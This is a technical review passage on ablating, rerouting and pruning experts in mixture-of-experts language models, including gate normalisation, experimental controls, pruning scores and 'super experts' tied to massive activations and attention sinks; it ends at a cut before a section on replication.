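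*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the gate rule by removing the same half of the experts from every MoE layer under both rules and averaging accuracy over nine multiple-choice tests. OLMoE scored 51.5% and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 61.2% with the original probabilities, compared with 48.1% and 56.5% with the inflated ones. MoNE, which replaces the missing experts with constant averages, scored 49.1% and 59.8%. Rerouting tokens to the remaining experts therefore did better than MoNE with the original probabilities and worse with the inflated ones.

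Moonlight and IBM's Granite, which rescale their gates in training, showed the opposite result. Rescaling over the new set of experts beat keeping the old denominator by 1.7 and 2.1 points. All four models did better with the rule their router had trained with, but when only a quarter of the experts were removed, the difference was too small to detect in Moonlight and Granite.

A related problem arises when fewer experts run and nothing fills the empty places. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, separate the number of experts that run, k₁, from the number used to normalise their gates, k₂:

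$$g_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in \text{top-}k_2}p_j},\qquad i\in\text{top-}k_1$$

Here p_i is the softmax probability of expert i over the whole layer. The main model tested, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, normally runs 8 of 256 experts per layer. Those eight hold only 18.2% of the probability on average, so rescaling multiplies their weights by about 5.5. With four experts running, the model lost 4.65 points on the knowledge test MMLU at k₂ = 4, which is removal with renormalisation, and 3.10 points at k₂ = 8, which is the same as zeroing the other four. At k₂ = 16 it lost only 0.35 points, too little to distinguish from no loss.

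Most of the apparent damage from losing four experts was therefore an effect of gate size. But restoring the gates to their trained size doesn't fully explain the recovery, because k₂ = 16 makes them smaller than they were in training. In the larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, however, the trained setting worked best.

*Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) supports the same caution. When it fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B with some of the selected expert slots left empty, rescaling the remaining gates consistently lowered accuracy. A reasonable default is to leave the other gates alone when a slot stays empty, and to apply the model's own normalisation when another expert fills it.

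The choice of experts matters as well as the size of their gates. Chen and Yao also kept eight experts running and gave them equal gates, which raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 50%. Choosing the eight at random raised it by 1,667%. But when they ran six experts and dropped the rescaling, which cut the total gate weight to less than a fifth of normal, perplexity rose by 356%. The same change in Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B raised it by only 0.7%, so sensitivity to gate size has to be measured for each model.

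Substituting one expert for another can reduce accuracy even when the gate weights still sum to one. Ali and colleagues replaced each removed expert with the most similar remaining expert, which received the removed expert's exact gate weight. In Granite, this kept the sum at one, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower than when the router picked the substitutes.

### One token or all, one layer or all

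Changing one expert at one token in one layer gives the cleanest measurement of a local effect. It can also miss a lot, because the later layers still work normally and may compensate. Their routers also receive a slightly different hidden state and may choose different experts. The measured effect includes these routing changes unless the experimenter records the normal routes and holds them fixed.

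Masking an expert on every token shows how the whole model behaves without it, but not where the damage occurred. Attention carries the altered states of earlier tokens forward, so a prediction can get worse even at a position where the masked expert would not have run.

The effects of disturbing separate layers don't simply add up. Sharma and colleagues masked the 40% of experts with the smallest weights in different parts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had it translate 100 programs between programming languages. They counted a translation as spoiled if it didn't stay close to the unmasked model's output. Masking the first 10 layers spoiled 36 translations, the middle 20 spoiled 33, and the last 10 spoiled 20. If these effects had added up, masking all 40 layers would have spoiled 89 translations, but it spoiled 45. Disturbing several layers together can also do harm even when disturbing each one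 alone does none. Yoon and colleagues changed routes in one layer at a time and leave open whether errors in different layers compound or cancel.

The same operation can also disturb one layer's output much more than another's. When Engmann and colleagues zeroed single experts in OLMoE, the layer's output changed by an average of 0.004 in the first layer and 0.170 in the last, about 41 times as much.

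### Fixed text or free generation

Many experiments measure the loss on a fixed text using teacher forcing, which means the model gets the correct previous tokens at every step. An early mistake therefore can't affect what follows, and researchers can compare two routes on the same token. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, so small errors can accumulate.

Ali and colleagues used general text to choose a quarter of OLMoE's experts and replaced them with averages. The model kept 92% of its multiple-choice accuracy, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require a written solution, fell from 45.5% to 2.4%. When they used mathematics text to choose the experts instead, the GSM8K score remained intact. Whether a quarter of the experts are dispensable therefore depends on both the text used to choose them and the task used to test the model.

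During free generation, an intervention changes the text, so later measurements are made on different tokens. Yoon and colleagues retrained one router and measured the share of tokens whose average probability under alternative routes was one half or less. On the original model's text, this share fell from 9.8% to 9.6%. On text written by the model with the retrained router, it was 8.2%. The length limit also affects results. Sharma and colleagues found that masked models drifted off the task when allowed 5,000 tokens, while a limit of 800 cut off valid answers.

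Even on fixed text, perplexity and accuracy can disagree. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite with half its experts removed, rerouting with inflated gates gave a lower perplexity than MoNE's averages (19.7 against 22.7) but also lower accuracy. Multiple-choice scores can also mislead, because a bias towards one answer letter can look like lost knowledge. After Ali and colleagues removed half of Moonlight's experts, the model answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. With one method of compensating for the removed experts, correcting for its preference for particular letters raised its score from 28.7% to 37.7%.

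### Controls

Several checks separate an expert's effect from the side effects of the method:

1. Run the modified code without disabling anything. Ali and colleagues required outputs identical to the original model's. They also found that MoNE's evaluation code silently gave the replaced experts fresh initial weights unless the model's file path named its architecture.
2. Switch the intervention off and confirm that the loss returns to its original value. Engmann and colleagues allowed a difference of 0.001 nats.
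3. Count the tokens that reach masked experts. The number must be zero, as Ali, Salomone and Sharma and their colleagues all confirmed in their experiments.
4. Disable an expert at a position where it wasn't running. For a single-token intervention, this should have less effect than disabling it where it was running, and ideally none.
5. Apply the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen experts in the same layers, and measure the effect on the same text.
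6. When forcing an expert in, force random experts from the same layer in with the same gate weight. If they change the output in the same way, the cause is probably the gate or the unfamiliar hidden state.

Random controls have to use the same text as the targeted test, because masking experts raises the loss more on some texts than others. Salomone and colleagues masked about ten random sets of 16 experts in Command A+ and set their threshold at the average rise in loss plus two standard deviations. The threshold was 0.64 nats for Arabic and 0.08 for code, so a rise of half a nat would be well above the threshold for code but below it for Arabic. Masking the experts they had chosen for general reasoning raised the loss on that subject by 0.10 nats, which was below its threshold of 0.19 but might have looked like a real effect without the random controls.

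A control that masks the same number of experts may not be enough, because masking 16 frequently used experts reroutes far more tokens than masking 16 rarely used ones. A stricter control also matches usage frequency or total gate weight. For a single token, a good comparison is another selected expert in the same layer with a similar gate weight.

"Random routing" also needs a precise description. Chen and Yao's random routing multiplied perplexity by about 18, while Hu and colleagues' random control on Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered GSM8K accuracy only from 86% to 75%. The models differ, but a model whose perplexity had risen eighteenfold would be unlikely to solve 75% of GSM8K problems, so the two controls probably replaced very different amounts of the normal routing.

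## Why removing most experts changes little

Disabling a single expert usually has very little effect. To test the effect of disabling more, Engmann and colleagues zeroed OLMoE's active expert with the highest gate weight, then the top two, and so on up to seven of the eight active experts. They did this at 500 token positions in each of six layers. The table gives the average rise in loss, in nats.

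| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.022 | 0.054 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.020 | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of eight experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nats, a 9% rise in perplexity. In layer 15, OLMoE's last, it raised the loss by 0.431 nats, a 54% rise in perplexity. The loss in layer 15 grows fairly evenly with each expert removed, although Engmann and colleagues describe a cliff there.

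These averages don't show the large errors on a few tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nats in every tested layer, including the last. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.63 nats, which leaves the correct token with 7% of its former probability or less. Even in layer 9, where the average rise was small, the worst-affected 5% of tokens lost at least half their probability.

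The experiment also disturbed only one layer at a time. When Ali and colleagues replaced a quarter of OLMoE's experts throughout the model, its score on school mathematics collapsed. A model that is little affected by losing most experts in one layer may still fail when it loses far fewer in every layer.

### Overlap between experts

Perhaps experts duplicate one another, so the remaining ones supply most of what a missing one did. In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue for a strong version of this idea. They studied DeepSeekMoE, an early DeepSeek model with two shared experts and 64 routed ones, six of which run for each token. In each layer, they compared the hidden state after adding only the top-weighted expert's output with the hidden state after adding all six outputs. The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.95 in some layers (1 means the vectors point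 the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles). They also report that using one routed expert instead of six raised perplexity by only 5%. However, their plot shows the logarithm of perplexity, so the 5% may refer to the logarithm, which would mean a larger rise in perplexity itself.

The cosine similarity is weak evidence of overlap, because both hidden states contain the same residual stream. Suppose the residual stream is a vector 10 units long, and two expert outputs are each 2 units long, at right angles to it and to each other. Adding each output separately to the residual stream gives two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 100/104, or about 0.96, although the cosine similarity of the outputs themselves is 0.

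Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Score Experts for One-Shot MoE Expert Pruning*, provide a better test. ("Pruning" means permanently deleting experts to save memory.) They split the change in a layer's output when expert e is masked into two parts:

$$y-y_{\text{mask}}=g_e\,E_e(x)+\rho$$

The first term is the removed expert's own contribution, which is lost. The second, ρ, is the total effect of rerouting, which includes the replacement's output and the changed gate weights of the other experts. In the earlier four-expert example, masking expert 1 lowered the output by 2.67, of which 2.49 was the expert's own contribution and 0.18 came from rerouting.

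If a masked expert were replaced by a near-copy, ρ would cancel most of the first term, and the layer's output would hardly change even if the masked expert's contribution was large. Liu and colleagues ranked the experts in four models on about half a million tokens of web text, once by the full change in the layer's output and once by the lost contribution alone. The sets of experts that the two rankings would delete usually overlapped by about 95% or more, and by more than 85% in the worst case, Qwen3-30B-A3B. This suggests that few experts have replacements that compensate for them unusually well. Because the comparison covers only rankings, it would not detect a replacement effect that reduced the damage equally for every expert. It still suggests that much of the tolerance to expert removal comes from outside the layer.

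### The residual stream and later layers

The residual stream carries the hidden state past a damaged layer, so later layers work on a slightly altered version of it. Engmann and colleagues traced how much of the alteration reaches the output in OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE, an older model with 60 routed experts per layer. In both models, experts with higher gate weights changed the layer's output more, at every layer examined. But in OLMoE, the size of this change was clearly related to the effect on the final token scores only in the last layer. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the two were related from layer 6 onwards, with rank correlations between 0.28 and 0.39.

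OLMoE's last layer has no later layer to compensate for a removed expert, which would explain why removals hurt most there. But this can't fully explain why an expert's gate weight on the current token reliably predicted the harm from removing it in that layer, because it didn't do so in the last layers of Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Both of those models have shared experts, which Engmann and colleagues never disabled, and OLMoE has none. That might account for the difference, but the three models differ in too many other ways to tell.

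Removing an expert can also change which experts run later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, measured this by splitting up the router's scores. A router's input is a normalised sum of everything earlier layers have added to the residual stream, so each score is approximately a sum too:

$$s_i\approx\frac{1}{c}\,w_i\cdot\Bigl(t+\sum_l a_l+\sum_l m_l\Bigr)$$

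Here w_i is the router's row of weights for expert i, t is the token's initial vector, a_l and m_l are the outputs of the earlier attention and MoE layers, and c is the normalising factor. An earlier expert that adds the same amount to all the scores does not change the route, so Li and colleagues measured influence by how much an expert's additions vary across the scores. In the four models they studied, MoE layers usually influenced later routing more than attention did, except in the first few layers.

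They then removed the direct contribution of each of the 64 experts in OLMoE's layer 1 from the router scores in layers 5, 10 and 15, one expert at a time. Removing expert 9's contribution changed the later rankings far more than removing any other expert's, and the other 63 had only small effects. Expert 9 also controls whether expert 14 in layer 4 becomes active, and both must be active to have their large effect on later routes. Some of the experts with this much influence are "super experts", the very few whose removal collapses a model. When an ordinary expert is removed, the later routers mostly pick the same experts as before, and those experts receive nearly the same input, so the disturbance has little chance to grow.

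Later components can also compensate for those that are removed. On sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", Li and colleagues found attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) in OLMoE that promote the right name. They also found backup heads, which normally have only a weak influence but take over when the first group are disabled. This is direct evidence that attention heads compensate for each other, but it is less clear whether experts do. Repeating the expert ablations with the later routes held fixed would at least show how much of the model's tolerance depends on rerouting.

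### Comparison with a dense model

If sparse routing itself makes a model tolerant of damage, similar damage should hurt a dense model more. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same laboratory, on 906 examples of 12 simple relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. They measured how often the right answer was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. Then they disabled the parts that had contributed most to the right answers.

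| Parts disabled | Fall in OLMoE's score | Fall in OLMo's score |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attention head | 0.06% | 16.5% |
| Ten most important attention heads | 9.4% | 50.4% |
| Most important 1% of feed-forward neurons | 35.5% | 96.2% |

The gap is large, and for attention heads it is larger than it looks, because OLMoE has only 256 heads to OLMo's 1,024. But Wang and colleagues compared only one pair of models, and OLMoE was trained on twice as much text, with more code and mathematics. The extra training may explain part of the difference, since disabling heads hurt OLMoE less as its training went on. Attention heads are also outside the MoE layers, so if sparse experts made them more robust, the effect was indirect.

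The last row also suggests that OLMoE may not spread its knowledge as thinly as it seems to, since disabling 1% of its neurons removed more than a third of its correct answers. Those neurons are spread over many experts, so disabling one expert at a time would disable only a few of them.

### The "standing committee"

Perhaps most removals are harmless because the model relies mainly on a small core of experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Specialization*, claim to have found such a core, which they call a standing committee. They grouped the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test into nine domains and recorded the router's probabilities in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In each layer, they looked for experts that ranked high in nearly every domain and whose rank varied little. In the layers they highlight, the committees have two to five members and together receive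 30% to 70% of the router probability. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of the 128 experts received 67%.

This may be largely due to where they measured. They read the router's probabilities only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts commonly end with the same cue for an answer, whether the question is about law or chemistry. The same few experts could then rank highest in every domain because they process that cue. Load balancing also makes it unlikely that five experts receive two thirds of the router's probability on all text. Committee membership also depends on the number of experts used per token. When Wang, Xu and colleagues reduced this number in OLMoE from eight to six, only 39% of the committee's members remained, and with four only 17% did.

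They acknowledge that they did not disable any committee members. Salomone and colleagues did something similar to that in Command A+, masking up to 32 of the 128 routed experts and choosing those most widely used across different kinds of text. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by about 11 percentage points in total. Salomone and colleagues conclude that the model's most shared experts are redundant.

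That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. MMLU-Pro accuracy here rests on one run of 80 questions, so the true fall could be anywhere from close to zero to close to 20 points. The test had no matched set of 32 random experts for comparison, and Command A+'s shared expert stayed active throughout. Salomone and colleagues also appear to identify experts by number and mask the same numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection with expert 30 in another, so some of the masked experts may have been little used in their own layers. The result is still evidence against the whole model depending on one small group of experts, at least if the mask included members of that group.

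### How a working expert can look useless

An expert can contribute to a prediction even if removing it changes little, because another expert may make the same contribution. Suppose a model is choosing between two words that would otherwise tie, and two experts each add 3 to the score of the right one. With both experts, the right word leads by 6 and has a probability of 99.8%. Removing one expert cuts the lead to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, which raises the loss by only 0.05 nats. Removing both cuts the probability to 50% and raises the loss by 0.69 nats, about 15 times as much. Removing the experts one at a time would therefore make both look nearly useless, even though the model's preference for the right word comes entirely from them.

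Salomone and colleagues cite a general warning that ablation has low recall when components are redundant, so it misses many of the parts that contribute. This applies to the backup attention heads in OLMoE. They compensate when an ordinary head is disabled, so the ablation understates that head's normal contribution. Disabling only a backup head reveals little of what it can do.

A finding that removing an expert changes little is more convincing if it holds when its likely substitutes are also disabled, and if the worst-affected tokens change as little as the average token. Even then, the finding applies only to the text tested.

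### Which experts are dispensable?

People who prune experts usually rank them by some recorded statistic and delete the lowest. Engmann and colleagues conclude that success in OLMoE's redundant early layers is weak evidence that a ranking found the unimportant experts. If almost any deletion in these layers is harmless, almost any ranking will appear to work. Their audit supports this view, since none of the four statistics predicted harm in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic.

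The audit could easily have missed small effects, however. With 200 positions per combination and a strict correction for multiple tests, a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations would pass only about one time in 20. Engmann and colleagues respond that their control, the gate weight on the current token, passed in OLMoE's last layer with the same number of positions. But that effect was 0.231, so it shows only that the audit could detect effects of about that size. The control also fails when held to the same two-test rule as the other results. On the rank-based test, which ruled out the strongest result in Qwen1.5-MoE, the control's p-value is 0.019, above its own corrected threshold of 0.01.

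The 60 results together may show a pattern, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs of the effects as inconsistent, as one would expect from chance. For the size of an expert's activations, the effect is positive in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and layer, with an average of 0.065. The two statistics based on activations have positive effects in 26 of 30 cases, compared with 18 of 30 for usage frequency and average gate weight. The results may share text positions and so may not be fully independent, but they suggest that an expert's output carries some information about its importance, and more than its usage frequency does.

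Experiments that delete experts from whole models point the same way, and much more strongly. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, score each expert by its average weighted output:

$$S_e=\frac{1}{|X_e|}\sum_{x\in X_e} g_e(x)\,\lVert E_e(x)\rVert$$

X_e is the set of tokens for which the router selects expert e, and the double bars denote the length of the output vector. Averaging over only these tokens protects specialists, which are rarely selected but contribute a lot when they are. Suppose one expert runs on 10% of tokens and contributes 1 each time, while a specialist runs on 1% and contributes 5. Averaging over all tokens would score them 0.10 and 0.05, so the specialist would be deleted first. REAP scores them 1 and 5, so it deletes the more frequently used expert instead.

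Lasby and colleagues compared REAP with deleting the least-used experts and with EAN, which adds up the lengths of an expert's outputs without multiplying them by the gate weights. They chose which experts to remove using text related to the tasks, and did not retrain the models. The table gives average scores on code generation, in percent.

| Model | Experts deleted | Unpruned | Least used | EAN | REAP |
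|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

In the first row, the three methods are interchangeable, as Engmann and colleagues would predict. In the last row, one method destroys the model's ability to write code while another, removing the same number of experts, leaves it almost intact. This is compatible with Engmann and colleagues' finding, because they zeroed one expert for one token, whereas pruning removes thousands of experts for all tokens. A score that is barely better than chance on a single token can still be useful when its small advantage accumulates over a whole model. Engmann and colleagues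 accept that their audit doesn't show that pruning by such statistics fails in practice. Lasby and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include random deletion, which would directly test whether a ranking matters.

The experts that REAP deletes are still useful for some tasks. With half its experts removed, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept nearly all of its coding ability, but its average on multiple-choice questions fell from 72.1% to 50.3%. When Lasby and colleagues used general web text instead of code to choose which experts to remove, several of the pruned models could no longer produce coherent code.

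Liu and colleagues found that no score for ranking experts was best for every model and task. The best scores for preserving a broad range of abilities were the average length, or average squared length, of an expert's output vector over the tokens it processes, without gate weights. Including usage frequency or gate weights in the score made the ranking depend more on the sample text, which helps only if the goal is to preserve one particular ability.

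All of these methods score experts separately, so they can't account for pairs that matter more together. *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proposes HOPE, which accounts for such pairs by squaring the total contribution removed from each token. Deleting two experts that each contribute 1 gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2 if they contribute to different tokens, but (1 + 1)² = 4 if they contribute to the same token. HOPE looks for the set of experts to delete that has the lowest total penalty. It uses only the lengths of the experts' outputs, so it can't distinguish two experts that reinforce each other from two that cancel out.

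With 40 to 50% of experts deleted, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among five methods and beat REAP by an average of 2.8 points on long programming tasks. The methods performed more similarly at lower deletion rates, as one would expect if redundancy protects a model until several related experts are removed.

Tseng and colleagues also show that the choice of sample text can greatly affect which experts seem expendable. They deleted the least-used half of the experts in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which originally solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. When they measured usage on programming exercises, the pruned model still solved 80%. When they measured it on records of a model repairing software, the pruned model solved 2%. HOPE used the same records and deleted the same number of experts, but kept the score at 92%.

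## The few experts whose removal collapses the model

Most experts can be removed one at a time with little effect, but some models depend heavily on a very small number of them. In July 2025, in a paper they have since revised, Su and colleagues reported that disabling three particular experts, which they call super experts, out of the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B leaves the model unable to reason through a mathematics problem.

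Researchers found these experts while looking for the source of massive activations, a few entries in the hidden state that can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already described these activations, but nobody had settled whether in an MoE model they come from all the active experts together, a few of them, or some other component.

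### The detection rule

For expert e in layer l, Su and colleagues record a_{l,e}, the largest absolute value that appears anywhere in the output of its down-projection (the expert's last matrix), before the gate weight scales it. A single token is enough to set this maximum. An expert counts as a super expert if

$$a_{l,e}>P_{99.5},\qquad a_{l,e}>\tfrac{1}{10}\,a_{\max},\qquad l\in L$$

P_99.5 is the 99.5th percentile of these values across the model, a_max is the largest of them, and L is the set of layers in which massive activations form.

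| Model | Super experts (layers count from 0) | Largest output | Cut-off (a tenth of it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | layer 1 expert 68, layer 2 expert 92, layer 3 expert 82 | 744 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | layer 3 expert 54, layer 4 expert 38 | 1,424 | 142.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | layer 1 expert 3 | 5,600 | 560 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | five routed experts in layers 8 to 33, five shared experts in layers 8 to 35 | 616 | 61.6 |

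In the three smaller models, super experts produce much larger outputs than other experts. Qwen3's super experts reach 744, 540 and 430, while the next-largest output in the model is 63.5. Su and colleagues varied the percentile from 95 to 99.9 and the fraction from 7% to 10%, and found the same number of super experts each time. They did not repeat this for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. Its tenth-largest output is 67.0, barely above the cut-off, so its count of ten super experts is less certain.

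Without the condition on layers, practically every model would have a super expert, because the largest output in a model always exceeds a tenth of itself. The condition also excludes some experts in the final layers that produce very large outputs but have no part in forming massive activations. Removing three of these from Qwen3's last layer raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71, so a large output isn't enough to make an expert critical.

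Su and colleagues found that the super experts stay the same across web text, Wikipedia, Chinese exam questions, school mathematics, code, legal documents and medical conversations. They also found the same three experts in four versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the base model to the ones trained further to follow instructions or to reason. Super experts therefore form during pretraining.

### What removal does

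Su and colleagues removed an expert by skipping it whenever the router selected it. For comparison, they removed the same number of random experts, drawn either from the whole model or from the same layers as the super experts.

| Model | Experts removed | Average score (%) | GSM8K (%) | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, direct answers | 3 | 70.2 → 55.0 | 89.6 → 42.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 | 1.93 |
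| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 → 43.9 | 37.8 → 9.8 | 6.31 → 10.75 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 67.8 → 49.4 | 57.3 → 24.3 | 3.84 → 6.23 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking mode | 3 | 69.4 → 4.0 | not in this test set | 8.70 → 59.86 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 | 75.6 → 1.8 | not in this test set | 3.33 → 5.18 | 0.44 |

The averages in the first three rows cover nine tests, mostly multiple choice. Those in the last two rows cover five harder tests in mathematics, science and programming. Removing experts at random never changed any of the averages by more than 0.4 points.

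These controls match the super experts in number and, in one version, in layer, but not in which tokens they process. The damage starts at the first token of the text, and three randomly chosen experts will usually include none that processed it. Removing other experts that process the first token would have been a stricter test.

The controls for DeepSeek-R1 have a bigger problem, because half of its ten super experts are shared experts, which run on every token. Its layers have 256 routed experts and one shared expert, so a random draw would almost never include a shared one, and Su and colleagues don't report matching the controls for expert type. Removing five ordinary shared experts might also do a lot of harm. Until someone tests this, the R1 result is weaker evidence than the Qwen3 result for the importance of a few rarely used experts.

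### When "collapse" is the right word

Qwen3 in thinking mode and DeepSeek-R1 do collapse. Both scored zero on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, where the intact models scored between 66% and 80%. Nearly every answer to MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, repeated itself until it reached the length limit. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen3 scored 18.7% and R1 scored 5.1%, while random guessing would score about 25%. Scores that far below chance suggest many outputs contained no usable answer.

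For the other rows, "severe damage" is more accurate than "collapse". Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite each kept almost three quarters of their average score. When it didn't have to reason at length, even Qwen3 fell only from 79.5% to 76.1% on ARC-easy, a set of simple science questions, and still solved 42% of the GSM8K problems.

With the same three experts removed, the same model averages 55.0 on the first group of tests and 4.0 on the second. Most of the nine tests in the first group only involve comparing the probabilities the model gives to a few supplied answers. The second group requires the model to write thousands of tokens, and errors accumulate as it writes.

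This also explains why perplexity is a poor guide to the damage. R1's loss rose by 0.44 nats, slightly less than Mixtral's, but R1 lost nearly all its capability. Perplexity on a fixed text doesn't reflect the errors that accumulate when a model generates its own. Even after the removal, R1's perplexity was 5.18, lower than that of an intact Qwen3.

### From the first token to all the others

Su and colleagues trace the damage to a chain of events that begins with a single token, usually the first one in the text:

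1. In the early layers, the router gives this token exceptionally high scores for the super experts. For other tokens the scores are spread much more evenly.
2. A few unusually large weights in the super experts' down-projections turn the token's state into huge output values. In Qwen3, all three experts write to the same place, entry 940 of the 2,048 in the hidden state.
3. The layer adds these outputs to the residual stream, which carries the massive activation through nearly all of the later layers.
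4. In those layers, attention heads at other positions direct most of their attention to this token. Such a token is called an attention sink.

In Qwen3, the massive activation builds up over three layers. Removing the super expert from one of them removes that layer's contribution, and removing all three experts eliminates the massive activation. Mixtral forms its massive activation in one layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes massive activations as emerging abruptly in one layer and then keeping a stable direction.

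A huge value leads to an attention sink through normalisation, which divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries before each attention layer. Suppose that one of 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the rest are about 1. The root mean square is 22.1, so normalisation shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.05 and leaves the large one at 45. Whatever the token was, its normalised state points almost entirely along one axis. Attention heads can learn to detect that direction because it is the same in every text.

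Heads need a sink because of how attention weights work. At each position, a head scores all the tokens so far and, like the router, turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The weights always sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies and give this as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks form. They cite a finding that in LLaMA and other common models, the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads. (The survey shares its lead author with the super-expert paper, so it isn't independent support for it.)

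For example, a head might give a score of 0 to 1,000 ordinary tokens and 10 to the sink, so that the sink gets 95.7% of the attention and the others share 4.3%. If the sink carries little information, the head copies very little. Su and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B, a dense model, fit this account. The vectors that heads copy from sink tokens are unusually short, but the sink's keys still match other tokens' queries well. If the sink's score falls to 0, the ordinary tokens' share rises to 99.9%, and the head, which used to add almost nothing, now adds an average of 1,000 unrelated tokens.

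### Attention before and after

To measure how much of the sink survives, Su and colleagues compare the attention on the first token before and after removal:

$$D_{\text{sink}}=1-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{p'_h}{p_h}$$

H is the number of attention heads, and p_h and p'_h are the shares of attention that head h gives the first token before and after the experts are removed. On web text, the value for Qwen3 was around 90% or higher across the layers. At 90%, a head that had given the first token 80% of its attention would give it about 8% after the removal.

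Removing the experts also removes the sink, but these figures are not enough to conclude that the massive activation is the reason. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, tests this more directly. It keeps Qwen3's expert 68 and deletes only the output entry that carries the huge value, at the first three positions. The sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 on, while a random change of the same size at the same positions had a much smaller effect. This control is stricter than removing random experts because it matches the position and size of the change.

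To narrow down the cause further, Su and colleagues zeroed only the large weight in each of the three super experts. Changing these three weights, out of 30.5 billion, was enough to make Qwen3 repeat itself. When asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25, the altered model started correctly and then repeated the same expressions of doubt over and over. The evidence is sample answers, not benchmark scores, but it suggests that the collapse depends very little on the rest of what these experts compute.

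The same thing happens in dense models, which have no experts. When Su and colleagues zeroed four such weights in Llama-3.2-1B and two in the image-and-text model LLaVA-V1.5-7B, both models produced repeated fragments of words. One early feed-forward layer in a dense model does what the super experts do in an MoE model.

### How often the router selects them

Qwen3's super experts are not among its busiest, despite their importance. Aleksandrov and colleagues recorded the router's choices while the model sorted online comments into categories such as insult and threat. The three super experts ran between 0.1 and 1.3 times as often as an average expert, or on roughly 0.6% to 8% of tokens. The inputs and answers averaged 153 tokens, so the lowest rate is about one token per comment.

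The sink needs only one token per comment. In all 232 inputs that Aleksandrov and colleagues checked, the super experts produced their largest output at the same early position, whatever the comment's content. That position held the word in the chat format that identifies the speaker. On plain text, the largest output came at the first token.

Low usage makes super experts easy to delete by accident. Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted a version of Qwen3 to the comment task with 200 learned input vectors, then removed the least-used half of the experts in each layer, about 3,000 in total. The deleted experts handled only 11% of the routing, but they included two of the super experts, and the model stopped giving readable answers. Its score fell from 0.82 to 0.33, which is what a model gets for never answering. When they deleted the same number of experts but kept the super experts, the score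 was 0.80.

The super experts a model needs can vary. Aleksandrov and colleagues deleted the least-used half of the experts in the original Qwen3, which doesn't have the learned vectors. This removed the same two super experts, but the model still gave readable answers. Every version that lost all three super experts stopped giving readable answers.

A similar accident explains a failure in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Ali and colleagues compared several ways of choosing half of its experts to delete. Deleting the least-used experts did far worse than the other methods, and it was the only method that deleted expert 54 in layer 3. Restoring that expert raised average accuracy by 5.5 points on one sample of text and 5.3 on another, closing 91% and 83% of the gap to their reference method. It would be worth checking whether lost super experts also explain why Kimi-K2 could hardly write code after Lasby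 and colleagues deleted its least-used experts.

### Where the finding replicates

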